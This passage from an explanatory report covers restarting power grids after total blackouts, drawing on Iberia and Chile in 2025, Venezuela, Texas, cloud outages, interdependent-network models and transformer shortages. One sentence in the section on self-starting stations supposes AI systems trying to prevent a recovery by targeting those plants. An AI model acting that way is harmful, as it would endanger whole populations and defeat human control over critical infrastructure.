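An old milking parlour, a mobile phone mast and a dockside crane with a driver can all serve as backups for more automated equipment, but they need electricity. If the whole grid is down, somebody has to restart it first. The Ukrainian crews of 2015 did not have to do this because the rest of their grid was still running.

A black start is the restart of a grid when nothing on it is running. Grid operators rarely attempt one and try hard to avoid it. In February 2021, for example, the Texas operator cut off power to millions of customers to avoid needing one. Most evidence on how well black starts work therefore comes from a few very large blackouts, including two in 2025.

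### From one generator to a working grid

Most large power stations can't start without electricity. A coal or gas plant has to run pumps, fans and control systems before it can generate, and most generators need a current to magnetise the rotor. The grid normally supplies this power, but in a black start the first generator has to start without it. Hydroelectric stations are good at this because a battery can run the controls and magnetise the rotor, and water turns the turbine once an operator opens the gates. Black starts have traditionally relied on hydropower or diesel engines to start large steam turbines, according to Industrial News' *After Iberia's blackout, the race to build fault-resilient infrastructure is on*, and plants of this kind are becoming scarcer as grids decarbonise.

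Operators then need a path from the first generator to a larger power station. They open breakers across the dead network so that switching on one line doesn't connect thousands of customers by accident. Then they close a chain of breakers leading to the larger station, which gives it the power to start its pumps and fans. A long line on this path pushes the voltage up when it carries little power, and equipment disconnects itself if the voltage gets too high. Operators can counter this with shunt reactors, large coils that pull the voltage down.

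The generators also need customers, but not too many at once. If demand exceeds generation, the missing energy comes out of the spinning machines, which slow down. The grid's frequency, normally 50 cycles a second (50 Hz) in Europe, falls with them. At first it falls at a rate of

*f* × *P* / (2 × *H* × *S*)

hertz per second. Here *f* is the normal frequency, *P* is the shortfall in power and *S* is the capacity of the generators that are running. *H* is the number of seconds for which the energy in their spinning parts could supply that capacity.

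If a single 100 MW generator with an *H* of 2.5 seconds is connected to a district that draws 10 MW more than the generator is producing, the frequency starts to fall by 1 Hz a second. According to the Spanish government's report on the 2025 blackout, generators in Spain must be able to run indefinitely above 48.5 Hz, but for only 30 minutes between 47.5 and 48.5 Hz. The frequency of the new grid could fall below 47.5 Hz in two and a half seconds if the turbine did not respond. On a national grid with 30,000 MW of similar generators running, connecting the same district would lower the frequency 300 times more slowly.

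A governor on the turbine makes the second-by-second corrections automatically by letting in more water or steam. The operators choose blocks of demand small enough for the governor to handle, and let the frequency settle before adding the next. The size of a block is hard to predict. After a few hours without power, fridges and heaters all start together, so a district may draw much more than usual. Rooftop solar panels can cause the opposite problem by coming back on by themselves, which leaves the generators with too little demand to run steadily.

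A restart therefore begins slowly and speeds up. If each block can be at most a share *b* of the demand already connected, going from an initial demand *D*₀ to full demand *D* takes about

ln(*D* / *D*₀) / ln(1 + *b*)

blocks. Take a grid with 25,000 MW of demand, blocks of 5 per cent and ten minutes for each block, all invented figures. Starting from 50 MW takes 128 blocks, or about 21 hours. Eight separate areas that each start from 50 MW and work at the same time need 85 blocks each, or about 14 hours, plus the time to join them. If a neighbouring country can supply the first 2,000 MW, 52 blocks are enough, and the job takes under nine hours. Real restarts are messier than this, but it is the basic reason why a live neighbour helps so much.

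Engineers call these separate areas islands. Before joining two of them, operators have to match their voltages and frequencies and bring their cycles into step. If one island runs at 50.0 Hz and the other at 50.1 Hz, they drift in and out of step every ten seconds. A full cycle is 360 degrees, so an operator who wants to close the breaker between them within 10 degrees of alignment has just over half a second. If the operator first brings the frequencies within 0.01 Hz of each other, the window grows to more than five seconds. Closing the breaker at the wrong moment can damage generators or shut both islands down. People can do this by hand, using a dial that shows how far out of step the islands are, though today a relay usually checks the match too.

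### Control, measurements and voice contact

People in different places have to coordinate at nearly every stage. Control room operators need voltage and frequency measurements to judge whether an island can take another block of load, and they need either remote control or crews at the substations to close the breakers. They also need to speak to staff at the power stations, because one station has to set the island's frequency while the others follow, and the staff need warning before a large block is connected.

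A working group's report on communications for restoration, published by Britain's electricity system operator, NESO, lists much the same needs: live data for running the network, information on the state of equipment, and voice contact between everyone involved. The group wanted all of these to keep working without intervention for at least 72 hours after a site loses mains power.

Voice contact matters even more if remote control fails. A crew can close a breaker by hand, but they can't know whether a power station 100 kilometres away is ready for more demand unless somebody tells them. So a restart with little automation would probably need more phone calls than a normal one.

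Some newer restart methods have no obvious manual version. Britain's Distributed ReStart project has shown that batteries, wind and solar can form islands able to re-energise parts of the transmission grid, Industrial News reports. An automatic controller balances each island, a job no operator could take over, and NESO's working group specified that the data for its fastest actions should arrive within 30 milliseconds. Using local batteries and wind farms is a sensible response to the loss of old black-start plants, but a country that relied on them entirely might lose the ability to restart its grid by hand.

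### Spain and Portugal, April 2025

On 28 April 2025 the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed in less than 90 seconds, and more than 50 million people lost power. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, published the final report of a 49-member expert panel in March 2026. The outage lasted up to 12 hours in Portugal and up to 16 in parts of Spain, according to the summary in Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* (2026).

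Gouverneur (2025), in *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025*, explains that Spain began its restart with supply from France and Morocco and later added black starts at its own power stations. Portugal began with black starts at two power stations and later got help from Spain. The times below come from Power Magazine, Power Peak Digest, the Spanish grid operator Red Eléctrica (2025) and an encyclopaedia article, *2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*.

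| Time | Since the collapse | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 12:44 | 11 minutes | First line from France to Spain is live |
| 13:04 | 31 minutes | Link from Morocco to Spain is live |
| By 13:30 | Under an hour | Spanish hydroelectric stations begin black starts |
| 15:30 | 3 hours | Eight black-start islands are running in Spain |
| 16:11 | 3 hours 38 minutes | First successful black start in Portugal |
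| 17:26 | 4 hours 53 minutes | Second successful black start in Portugal |
| 18:36 | 6 hours | Portugal reconnects to Spain |
| 00:22 | 11 hours 49 minutes | Portugal's transmission grid is fully back |
| 04:00 | 15 hours 27 minutes | All Spanish transmission substations are live |
| 07:00 | 18 hours 27 minutes | 99.95 per cent of Spanish demand is back |

Spain had a live line from France more than three hours before Portugal managed its first black start. According to the Spanish government's report, early supply from France and Morocco let operators build the first islands in Catalonia, the Basque Country and Andalusia. Those islands powered the pumps and other equipment at gas plants, which then supplied the rest of the grid. The sequence was the same as in a usual black start, except that the first power came from foreign grids instead of a generator.

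Several local restarts failed, including those in Galicia, eastern Asturias, Cantabria, Levante, Toledo and Andalusia, and operators had to re-energise these regions from neighbouring ones. According to Power Magazine, the panel found that some black-start units were hard to start, and that some islands were unstable because operators couldn't control the renewable generation in them or see what small generators were doing. Voice systems also failed at distributors and power stations. The national grid operators' own voice systems kept working, but these are of limited use if distributors and power stations can't be reached.

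Spain would probably have recovered even if France and Morocco had gone dark as well, though more slowly. The IEA's *Electricity 2026* (2026) credits the foreign links with significantly speeding up the restoration, but Spain also had its own black-start islands running within three hours, and Portugal started two plants without outside supply. The regions where local attempts failed would have had to wait for islands elsewhere in Spain to grow, and those islands would have been more fragile without the French grid to steady them. In the invented example above, losing the neighbour's 2,000 MW lengthens recovery from nine hours to 14 or 21. This is a serious delay, but recovery still takes hours rather than weeks, provided that the equipment is undamaged and staff can still communicate.

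The panel recommended realistic tests of black-start units and islands every three years, and joint exercises for grid operators, distributors and other key users at least that often. It also recommended that grid operators and key power stations have at least 24 hours of voice contact and measurements that don't depend on public telecoms networks, which would have covered this entire restart. Power Magazine describes the tests as mandatory, whereas T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* (2026) gives the interval as "preferably every 3 years". The difference may be small, because the panel's recommendations are voluntary and it has no mandate to monitor whether anyone follows them.

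### When manual switching was too slow

The Spanish blackout is good evidence that manual control isn't always the safer option. Spain had shunt reactors that could have lowered the voltage, but control-room operators had to decide when to connect them, and they ran out of time.

The same method had worked minutes earlier. After a series of power swings across the grid, operators saw voltages rising and connected five reactors between 12:26 and 12:28, according to the Spanish government's report. At 12:32 the voltage began to climb again. About 58 per cent of reactor capacity was in use at that point, and operators couldn't connect the rest soon enough, according to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026). Some of the reactors were off because operators had disconnected them during the swings, when the voltage was too low.

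A transformer near Granada disconnected, cutting off 355 MW of generation. Spain and Portugal began to fall out of step with the rest of Europe 22 seconds later. Each wind or solar plant that disconnected pushed the voltage higher, because those plants had been helping to hold it down. Connecting five reactors in two minutes had been fast enough for the earlier voltage rise but was too slow for this cascade. The panel recommended controlling the reactors automatically.

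Automation did not prevent the collapse either. Automatic schemes in both countries cut off customers as the frequency fell, as intended. But their designers had mainly planned for a shortage of generation, and this collapse came from high voltage. According to the Spanish government's report, cutting demand probably pushed the voltage even higher.

A device that connects a reactor when the voltage passes a set level doesn't need AI, so people could keep it while removing AI from the grid. Removing all automatic control would be much riskier, and on a grid with a lot of wind and solar power, it might cause the blackout that people were trying to prevent.

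### Chile, February 2025

A manual intervention set off Chile's blackout of 25 February 2025. Work to resynchronise a communications module in a power line's protection system unexpectedly tripped both circuits of the line, according to *Chilean Grid Blackout of February 2025* (Velar, 2025), a presentation by a manager at the country's grid coordinator. The line had been carrying 1,800 MW from north to south, and the grid split in two 1.6 seconds after the trip. The centre and south collapsed in about four seconds, and the north lasted about four minutes. About 98 per cent of the population lived in the affected regions, according to the IEA.

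In simulations, the centre and south stayed stable after the mistake if all the protective equipment worked correctly. In reality, 1,450 MW of generation disconnected earlier than expected, and the scheme for shedding demand malfunctioned. Velar attributes the collapse to several failures by equipment owners to follow the grid rules.

Chile also had trouble restarting its grid. Several black-start plants failed to synchronise with the grid. SCADA systems failed at several regional restoration centres, so staff could not monitor or control black-start plants and transmission equipment. One of the largest transmission companies lost its SCADA for three hours. Black-start capacity was also unevenly spread, with only 15 MW for Arica and Iquique in the far north and 1,728 MW for a group of areas around Santiago and Valparaíso.

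Even so, 90 per cent of regulated demand was back within nine hours, and all demand within 24 hours. Regulated demand comes from households and smaller businesses on set tariffs, so the 90 per cent figure leaves out many mines and other large users. The IEA reports that the system returned to normal at about nine the next morning, nearly 18 hours after the blackout began.

Chile is a better test than Spain of whether a grid can restart using its own power plants, because its links to neighbouring grids are very small. Its recovery is also encouraging for cases where automation is partly lost, because operators restored power to most customers the same day even though important control systems were down for part of it. But the large transmission company regained its SCADA after three hours. A restart would be much harder if every company's control system stayed down for a week, and Chile's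 recovery provides little evidence of how long that would take.

### Venezuela, March 2019

Venezuela reportedly had much more trouble restarting its grid in 2019. Power failed across most of the country on 7 March, and some areas were still without it about a week later. According to press reports, repeated attempts to restart the grid failed, sometimes after power had briefly returned. Engineers and former employees blamed years of poor maintenance and the loss of skilled staff, many of whom had left the country. The government blamed sabotage and an American cyberattack.

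Venezuela gets most of its electricity from hydropower, especially the Guri dam, and this should have made a black start easier. But Guri is hundreds of kilometres from Caracas, so operators had to energise very long lines, where voltage is hard to control. Many of the gas and oil plants closer to the cities were out of service, so operators had few larger stations to restart once energised lines reached them.

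The disagreement over the cause makes this weaker evidence than the Spanish or Chilean blackouts, and the effect of missing staff is hard to separate from that of broken equipment. But the two together plausibly made the restart take days instead of hours. A country that had let automation replace most of its experienced grid engineers could have the same staffing problem even if its equipment were in excellent condition.

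### Britain's restoration standard

Britain's Electricity System Restoration Standard requires the system operator to be able to restore 60 per cent of demand in each region within 24 hours and all demand within five days. Everything needed to meet the standard must be in place by 31 December 2026. When NESO's working group wrote its report, the operator was planning to restore 60 per cent of national demand within 24 hours, with differences between regions, so the standard's regional requirement was stricter than the existing plan.

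Even after the deadline, meeting the standard will mean having plans, contracts and equipment in place. NESO can test a black-start plant or a single island, but it can't shut down the whole country's grid to check that power can be restored within five days. Estimates of how long a full restoration would take come from modelling shutdowns of varying severity.

Spain and Chile both restored nearly everything within a day, but Britain's five-day standard has to allow for worse events than a grid collapse that leaves equipment intact. Britain might also have less outside help than Spain did.

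A five-day restart could also outlast the backup power at some substations. Britain's baseline is for core substations to keep their protection and control systems working for 72 hours without outside power, a figure that goes back to a 2006 exercise called Phoenix. Most substations would get power back well before then. But if one were still without power after three days, its batteries could be flat, and somebody would have to bring a generator before operators could safely switch it on.

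## Can systems that depend on one another be restarted together?

Getting a generator to a substation whose batteries are flat takes diesel, a lorry and a way to phone the driver. In a long blackout, filling stations can't pump diesel and phones stop working, so there may be a circular dependency, where the people restarting the grid need things that only a working grid can provide.

### Drawing the loops

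The table shows the main dependencies among power, telecoms, fuel, water and payments. An arrow means "needs", as in "telecoms → power".

| Dependency | Reason |
|---|---|
| Power → telecoms | Operators coordinate a restart by phone and data link |
| Power → fuel | Gas plants burn gas as the pipeline delivers it |
| Power → water | Many power stations use water for steam and cooling |
| Telecoms → power | Masts and exchanges run on mains electricity |
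| Telecoms → fuel | Backup generators burn diesel |
| Fuel → power | Gas processing plants and filling stations use electric pumps |
| Fuel → payments | Suppliers usually want payment |
| Water → power | Electric pumps lift the water |
| Payments → telecoms | Card terminals have to reach the bank |

Some loops are short, such as power → telecoms → power, and others are longer, such as fuel → payments → telecoms → fuel. They are hard to avoid. If each of the five systems needs at least one of the others, following the arrows from any system leads back to one already visited within five steps.

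No system in a closed loop can start first, because each needs another to be running already. An outside source must meet one of those needs, for example a tank of diesel or a power line from a neighbouring country. One outside source is enough for a simple loop, since the system it starts can then start the one that depends on it, and so on around the loop. But if a system belongs to several loops, outside sources must meet a need in each one, because a gas-fired plant, for example, can't run without gas even if its phone line works.

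Whether systems can be restarted together also depends heavily on how much each one needs the others. A phone mast with no grid power and no battery stops completely, while a grid without phones may still restart slowly if crews can reach the breakers.

### Two networks that collapse together

The best-known mathematical model of this problem makes every dependency as strong as possible. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009), an early version of a 2010 paper in *Nature*, describes two networks with the same number of sites, such as power stations and telephone exchanges. Each site is linked to an average of *k* random sites in its own network. Each power station also depends on one exchange, which depends on it in turn.

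An accident destroys some sites and leaves a share *p* of them intact. Some of the remaining sites stop working because the losses cut them off from the main cluster in their own network. Their partners in the other network then stop too, which cuts off more sites, and failures spread back and forth between the networks until no more sites fail.

The share of sites still working at the end, *P*, follows from a short argument. A site has on average *kP* links to the working cluster, and because the links are random, the chance that it has none is exp(−*kP*). In a single network, a site works if it survived the accident and has at least one such link, so

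*P* = *p*(1 − exp(−*kP*)).

With two networks, a site and its partner each need a link to the cluster in their own network. The bracket therefore appears twice:

*P* = *p*(1 − exp(−*kP*))².

The square makes the collapse abrupt. When *P* is small, the bracket is close to *kP*. In the single network the right-hand side is then about *pkP*, so a small cluster can persist if *pk* is just above 1, and the cluster shrinks gradually to nothing as *p* falls to 1/*k*. With two networks it is about *pk*²*P*², which is far smaller than *P*, so a small cluster can't persist and the cluster must still be fairly large just before it collapses.

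To find where it disappears, write *x* for *kP* and rearrange the equation:

*pk* = *x* / (1 − exp(−*x*))².

The right-hand side is smallest when exp(*x*) = 1 + 2*x*, which gives *x* ≈ 1.2564 and *pk* ≈ 2.4554. If *p* is below 2.4554/*k*, the only solution is that nothing works. Just above that point, a share 1.2564/*k* still works. (The paper's abstract gives 2.445, but its own derivation gives 2.4554.)

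Suppose each site has four links on average. If 62 per cent of sites survive the accident, 37 per cent of the coupled system ends up working, but if 61 per cent survive, none of it does. In a single network, the same difference in survival would only reduce the working share from 55 to 54 per cent.

Gao, Buldyrev and colleagues (2010), in *Robustness of a Network of Networks*, extended the result to *n* networks by replacing the square with the power *n*. Under their formula, five networks with four links per site collapse completely after losing about 4 per cent of sites. The networks are more fragile if the dependencies form a ring with random links, so that a power station needs an exchange, the exchange needs a pumping station, and the pumping station needs some other power station. Each chain then passes through a large share of the sites before it closes. With a million sites in each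 network, about 14 failures would bring down almost everything. If each chain instead returns to the power station where it began, the ring adds no extra fragility, which is a decent argument for keeping dependencies local.

### When connections help

Real infrastructure is much less fragile than this model, which has no batteries, operators or repairs. Each site in the model also depends entirely on a single supplier. *Interdependent networks* (2010) found that weakening the dependence between the two networks turns the abrupt collapse into a gradual one.

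In *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency*, a 2014 preprint of a paper published in 2017, Korkali, Veneman and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion for most designs. In their model of the Polish grid, which had 2,383 sites, losing a line pushes its power onto other lines and may overload them. They connected some of the sites to a communications network, which let a control centre see overloads and reduce supply or demand before more lines failed. Then they disabled 5 per cent of the sites at random.

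Korkali and colleagues found that the grid did better as they connected more of its sites to communications sites, even in a version where communications sites could fail when they lost power. Connections made the grid more vulnerable only if losing a communications site immediately shut down the generators and cut off the customers at the matching grid site. They considered such a system badly designed and substantially different from industry practice.

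So the abrupt collapse is probably a poor guide to how a real blackout spreads. But Korkali and colleagues modelled only the spread of a failure, and a network that helps stop a blackout may still be one people need to recover from it.

### Networks that repair each other

Danziger and Barabási (2020), in *Recovery Coupling in Multilayer Networks*, argue that infrastructure depends on other infrastructure mostly for repair. A flooded road, for example, doesn't cause a power cut, but it stops the repair crew from getting there. They point out that in the Italian blackout of 2003, telecoms failures made it harder for operators to communicate and prolonged the recovery, but did not spread the blackout. It therefore doesn't really fit its usual description as a case of failures spreading back and forth between power and telecoms.

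To test the idea, they recorded over 5 million US power outages in 2019 from utilities' online maps. After a tropical storm flooded roads around Houston that September, crews repaired more than 95 per cent of outages over 30 km from the flooded roads within ten hours, but 40 per cent of those within 5 km took longer. A shortage of crews should have slowed repairs across the whole area, so the flooded roads probably caused the delays.

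In their model, crews repair a network at the rate

*r* × (1 − *α*(1 − *y*)).

Here *r* is the normal repair rate, *y* is how much of the supporting network works nearby, and *α* is how much repairs depend on that support. If two networks support each other and *α* is 1, there are two stable outcomes. Both networks recover after a small shock, but after a large enough one, neither has enough connected sites left to support repairs in the other, and both stay down. Danziger and Barabási call this a "catch 22". It can persist even when *r* is high, so restarting a failed system is harder than keeping a damaged one running.

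If *α* in the formula is 0.9, crews still work at a tenth of their normal speed when the supporting network is dead. That can be enough to begin the recovery if new damage doesn't arrive faster than they can repair it. A few crews with radios and full fuel tanks could therefore matter far more than their share of the normal workload suggests.

Researchers at VTT, Finland's technical research centre, simulated the joint restart of power and telecoms in *On restorability of electricity distribution and telecommunication networks by remote operations* (2018). A site in either network could return only if it had both power and a telecoms connection. Across many randomly generated layouts, the two networks recovered to about the same extent, however robust each was internally. The range of the mobile masts was a key factor, and complete restoration needed quite a long range, presumably because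 operators can control a switch remotely only if it is within range of a mast with power. If the switch that feeds the next district is out of range, remote restoration stops there until somebody drives out to operate it.

### Gas and electricity in Texas

Texas nearly had to restart a loop of this kind in February 2021. During a severe freeze, the state's gas production fell 70.1 per cent below its January average, according to FERC, the US energy regulator. The Texas grid lost more than half its generating capacity. Argonne National Laboratory (2021) reported that the grid operator, ERCOT, cut off 10 to 20 GW of demand from 15 to 17 February to prevent a total blackout.

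Some of those cuts reached the gas industry, which needs electricity to produce and process the gas that power stations burn. ERCOT had not expected this, according to *Final Report Released on February Electric Grid Outages* from MMUA, a Minnesota utilities association. Many gas sites were missing from the lists of critical customers, so nobody knows exactly how much the cuts contributed.

Freezing weather reduced gas production more than the mutual dependence of gas and power did. FERC attributed 43.3 per cent of the decline to freezing temperatures and weather, and 21.5 per cent to power losses at gas facilities, which came from both fallen lines and deliberate cuts. The split is a little uncertain because some equipment may have frozen after its electric heaters lost power.

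ERCOT was lucky to avoid a black start. According to press reports, more than half of its main black-start generators were out of action at some point during the freeze. Their performance led to *Blackstart and Next-Start Resource Availability in the Texas Interconnection* (2023), in which FERC and NERC, the body that oversees the reliability of North American grids, studied whether Texas could restart its grid.

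Most of the black-start generators burned gas, and in most cases the gas industry can't produce, process or move gas without electricity. ERCOT's simulations showed that it had enough black-start generators, but ERCOT assumed that gas would keep flowing throughout the blackout, so the simulations didn't test the gas supply's dependence on electricity.

Backup fuel could allow black-start plants to restart without a gas supply, and ERCOT planned to require 72 hours' worth at each plant from 2024, with exemptions if it couldn't find enough plants. But one company said its generators might have to run on gas before they could switch to oil, or need outside electricity to start on oil, so they might not start if both gas and electricity were out. Several companies said their plants burned oil faster than lorries could replace it.

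People in the two industries also had trouble coordinating. Many companies in the study did not know whom to contact in the other industry in an emergency. After the storm, one transmission company's list of priority customers grew from about 200 to more than 2,000 because facilities added themselves. Operators can't tell from a list that long which gas compressor to reconnect in the first hour.

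### Coal, power and rail in North Korea

North Korea shows that a loop can keep an economy depressed for years without stopping it completely. In the 1990s the country relied heavily on coal for electricity, moved much of the coal on electric railways, and needed electricity to pump water out of its mines. Trade with the Soviet bloc collapsed in the early 1990s, and floods damaged mines in the middle of the decade. With less coal, the power stations produced less electricity, so the mines and trains delivered even less coal.

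Farming depended on the same supplies. Fertiliser factories and irrigation pumps ran short of energy, harvests fell, and the railways struggled to distribute what food there was. Estimates of deaths in the famine range from about 240,000 to 3.5 million, in a population of roughly 22 million.

The energy loop was one cause of the famine, alongside lost imports, floods and government policy, and nobody can say how many of the deaths it caused. The case is still a warning about manual fallback. North Korea had plenty of people used to manual work, but their labor did not restore the coal, electricity and transport they needed.

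### Recovery tools that need the failed system

Software companies can create circular dependencies without noticing, because they often use their own services to run and repair those services. On 4 October 2021, for example, Facebook's DNS servers, which translate website names into network addresses, lost contact with the company's main data centres. According to Engadget, the servers then stopped advertising the routes that let other computers find them. The servers still worked, but engineers couldn't connect to them, and many of the internal tools for fixing network problems also relied on DNS.

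Facebook had to send people to the data centres to start the recovery from outside the loop of systems that depended on one another. Communications of the ACM reported that engineers had trouble getting into the buildings, and that the outage lasted from just before midday, US Eastern Time, until the evening.

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had a longer failure at its Virginia data centres on 19 and 20 October 2025. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes how two copies of an automated program interfered with each other and deleted the network addresses of DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services use. The automation could not repair the mistake, so people had to fix it manually.

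| Time (US Pacific) | Since the start | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 23:48 | 0 | DynamoDB's addresses disappear |
| 00:38 | 50 minutes | Engineers find the cause |
| 01:15 | 1 hour 27 minutes | Temporary fixes restore key internal tools, which allows further recovery |
| 02:25 | 2 hours 37 minutes | Engineers restore the addresses |
| 04:14 | 4 hours 26 minutes | Engineers limit new work and begin restarting the system that manages servers |
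| 05:28 | 5 hours 40 minutes | That system has regained contact with all its servers |
| 10:36 | 10 hours 48 minutes | The network system clears its backlog |
| 14:20 | 14 hours 32 minutes | The main disruption ends |

AWS repaired the original fault in less than three hours, but the disruption lasted nearly 12 hours more. While DynamoDB was down, the system that manages AWS's physical servers had gradually lost contact with them. When the database came back, this system tried to reconnect to them all. The attempts took so long that they timed out and went back into the queue, and the system stopped making progress. AWS calls this "congestive collapse" and says it had no established recovery procedure for it.

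Suppose a manager can reconnect 100 servers a minute and each attempt expires after five minutes. It can handle a queue of 500. But if 5,000 servers try at once, most attempts expire while they wait, and the manager may keep working on requests that have already expired. The remedy is to let servers in gradually, as grid operators do when they reconnect customers in blocks. Phone networks face a similar surge in a blackout. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Why telecommunications were so vulnerable during the blackout* (2025), an engineer says that everyone wants to communicate just as fewer routes are available.

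Both companies recovered within a day or so, which suggests that skilled engineers can break a dependency loop they had not planned for. But they had electricity, phones and transport. AWS was also able to switch off the faulty automation worldwide until it was fixed, without losing DynamoDB again.

### Which reserve decides the outcome?

The following figures are illustrative. Suppose a country's grid collapses. Restarting it takes 120 hours if operators and crews can't talk to each other and 16 hours if they can, which is about how long Spain took in 2025. Crews rely on ordinary mobile phones. The phone masts have 6 hours of battery power, and the core sites that route the calls have 72 hours of diesel.

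A call needs both a mast and a core site, so the phones work for 6 hours. By then the restart is 6/16, or 37.5 per cent, complete. The remaining 62.5 per cent takes 75 hours at the slower pace, and the whole outage lasts 81 hours. In general, if communications last *R* hours and *R* is no more than 16, the outage lasts

*R* + 120 × (1 − *R*/16) = 120 − 6.5*R* hours.

Each extra hour of battery life at the masts shortens the outage by 6.5 hours, until the batteries and the outage both last 16 hours. More diesel at the core sites doesn't shorten the outage, because the masts have already stopped.

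The answer changes if control rooms, power stations and substations have direct lines through the core sites and don't need the masts. Communications then last 72 hours, far longer than the restart takes. These lines matter even more if staff first have to work out what failed and whether the control systems are safe to use.

| Delay before the restart begins | Outage with mobile phones and 6-hour batteries | Outage with mobile phones and 16-hour batteries | Outage with direct lines through core sites |
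|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81 hours | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 12 hours | 132 hours | 106 hours | 28 hours |
| 24 hours | 144 hours | 144 hours | 40 hours |
| 60 hours | 180 hours | 180 hours | 102 hours |

With no delay, 16-hour batteries work as well as direct lines. After a 24-hour delay, they are no better than 6-hour batteries, because both run out before anyone can use them. With direct lines, diesel at the core sites becomes the limiting reserve once the delay passes 56 hours. A reserve that lasts long enough for an ordinary blackout may therefore be too short for a correlated automation failure, even if the restart itself is no harder.

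The example treats the phones as either on or off for the whole country. In practice, masts would come back as their districts regained power, which would shorten the longer outages, but substation batteries could also run flat, which would lengthen them. If the grid can't restart without communications, then with 6-hour batteries the outage would last until somebody found another way to communicate.

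The difference between 16 and 81 hours could matter a lot to other services. A town with two days of water in its tower, like Braham, would need manual pumping only in the longer outage.

### What can break a loop after everything fails?

When systems fail simultaneously, fuel deliveries stop, so power plants' stored fuel has to last until the restart. How long it lasts depends heavily on the type of fuel. Monken (2017), of the US grid operator PJM, noted in *Interdependency effects on the electricity grid following a "Black Sky" hazard* that coal plants routinely kept up to six months of fuel on site, while gas plants without a pipeline supply stopped within hours. Nuclear plants had up to 18 months of fuel but were not authorised to run without electricity from the grid. A country that replaces coal with gas may therefore cut its emissions but lose one way of generating power while fuel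 deliveries are stopped.

Radio also keeps working if it has its own power and doesn't pass through the failed network. Public networks are a poor substitute. Monken estimated that grid control centres had three to five days of backup power, but said that the communications they relied on were less well prepared. The engineer interviewed by Science Media Centre Spain said that mast batteries last a few hours, and that every piece of equipment between two callers needs power. The engineer suggested low-orbit satellites, which run on solar panels. These would help in an ordinary blackout, but satellite networks are highly automated, so they might fail too if automation failed everywhere at once.

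Self-starting power stations can still start after a simultaneous failure if staff can operate them without the failed controls. *Frequency Nadir-Constrained Power System Restoration Planning with Energy Storage* (2026) lists hydro plants and combustion turbines as the typical kinds. Hydro plants already have their energy stored behind the dam, but combustion turbines need fuel. If many self-starting stations use the same compromised controller, they could fail together. There are also few of them, which would make them obvious targets for AI systems trying to prevent a recovery.

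Help from unaffected regions is often the quickest way out of a dependency loop, but it is unavailable when a failure hits every region. heise online's *Berlin power outage* describes how mobile operators brought in generators and turned antennas in neighbouring districts towards the dark area after an arson attack cut power to part of the city. Vodafone had 29 of its 39 affected masts working by the Monday after the attack, and it used snowploughs to get a large generator to another site. Grid operators also rely on their neighbours. Monken credited outside electricity for much of the recovery after Hurricane Sandy, when US utilities restored power to 70 per cent of 8.5 million customers within five days. Standard recovery plans assume that such help is available.

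Without power from outside the blackout, operators have to restart the grid from generation inside it and decide who gets the first electricity. Monken described US black-start plans that gave priority to nuclear plants, power stations that would suffer damage if they stayed off, and the gas industry. These are sensible choices for restarting a grid, but they leave little power for other essential services, which are unlikely to be reconnected before their own backups run out. Those services include telecoms, so leaving them until later could cut off communications that the rest of the restart needs.

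## Are there enough spares, tools and clean copies to rebuild?

A black-start plan depends on equipment working once power reaches it, as most did in the Spanish and Chilean blackouts. Equipment that has only stopped needs power and staff to restart it in the right order. Damaged equipment also needs parts, which can take years to arrive. Equipment is untrusted if an attacker may have changed its software. It may seem to run normally, but staff need a clean copy of the software before they can rely on it.

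A correlated automation failure would probably leave a mixture of all these. Most pumps, lines and turbines would be intact, because losing a computer doesn't usually break the machine it controls. But software can break machines, as it did in a 2007 US government test known as Aurora, when engineers wrecked a diesel generator by remotely opening and closing its breaker out of step with the grid.

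### Waiting for transformers

Large power transformers, which change the voltage between power stations, long-distance lines and local networks, are among the hardest parts of a grid to replace. The largest weigh about 400 tons, and manufacturers make only about 1.3 of each design on average, according to the US energy research agency ARPA-E (2026). So a spare built for one substation often won't suit another.

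Buyers can wait up to four years for a large transformer, according to a survey in the IEA's *Building the Future Transmission Grid* (2025), and the average wait has almost doubled since 2021. *Material and Equipment Unavailability*, by MRO, which oversees grid reliability in central North America, puts the wait for large substation transformers at one to two years before 2020 and more than five in 2024, with some critical components taking over seven. In *Strengthening America's Grid Supply Chain*, Jereza (2026), a US Department of Energy official, gives two years or more for critical grid equipment in general. The estimates cover different regions and equipment, but all are far longer than a city could manage without electricity.

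Much of the wait is probably time spent behind other orders. The IEA reports that manufacturers had a record backlog in 2024, after the value of orders rose by a third in a year. In an emergency, a government could give priority to orders for damaged substations, or take units being built for other customers if the voltages matched. But factories need electricity, for example to run drying ovens and high-power test laboratories, so a factory inside the blackout can't help until its power returns.

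Many countries would also depend on imports. China, South Korea, Türkiye and Italy accounted for half of world trade in power transformers in 2023, and China alone for a quarter. Manufacturers including Hitachi, Siemens Energy and South Korea's HD Hyundai Electric are adding capacity. In April 2026 the US president called the country's capacity to produce transformers and other grid equipment "dangerously limited" in the *Presidential Determination Pursuant to Section 303 of the Defense Production Act* (Federal Register, 2026). He was justifying public spending on factories, so he had a reason to stress the shortage, but the waiting times support his claim.

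Published figures on waiting times for spares are much better than those on stocks of them. US companies have schemes for sharing some spares, but the Climate Leadership Council's *The Next Project Vault Should Protect America's Power Grid* says these mostly provide specific components to large utilities and leave out smaller ones. A mandatory US planning standard makes utilities assess the effect of long waiting times, but MRO points out that it doesn't require a firm solution.

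### Spares for one failure at a time

Utilities usually size their stock of spares for failures that happen independently. Suppose a utility has 100 transformers, each with a 1 per cent chance of failing in a given year. If a replacement takes a year to arrive, three spares give the utility about a 98 per cent chance of covering every failure at any given time. If a replacement takes four years, the utility needs eight spares for the same protection, because more transformers are likely to fail before the replacement arrives.

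Ten such utilities would need 80 spares if each kept its own. If they shared, and every spare fitted everywhere, 53 would protect them equally well, because they are unlikely to all have unusually many failures at the same time. But if one event destroyed 30 per cent of the transformers at each utility, they would need 300 replacements. Separate stocks would cover 27 per cent of the losses and the shared stock only 18 per cent. Sharing is a sensible way to prepare for ordinary failures, but the savings rest on the assumption that the utilities won't all need spares at once.

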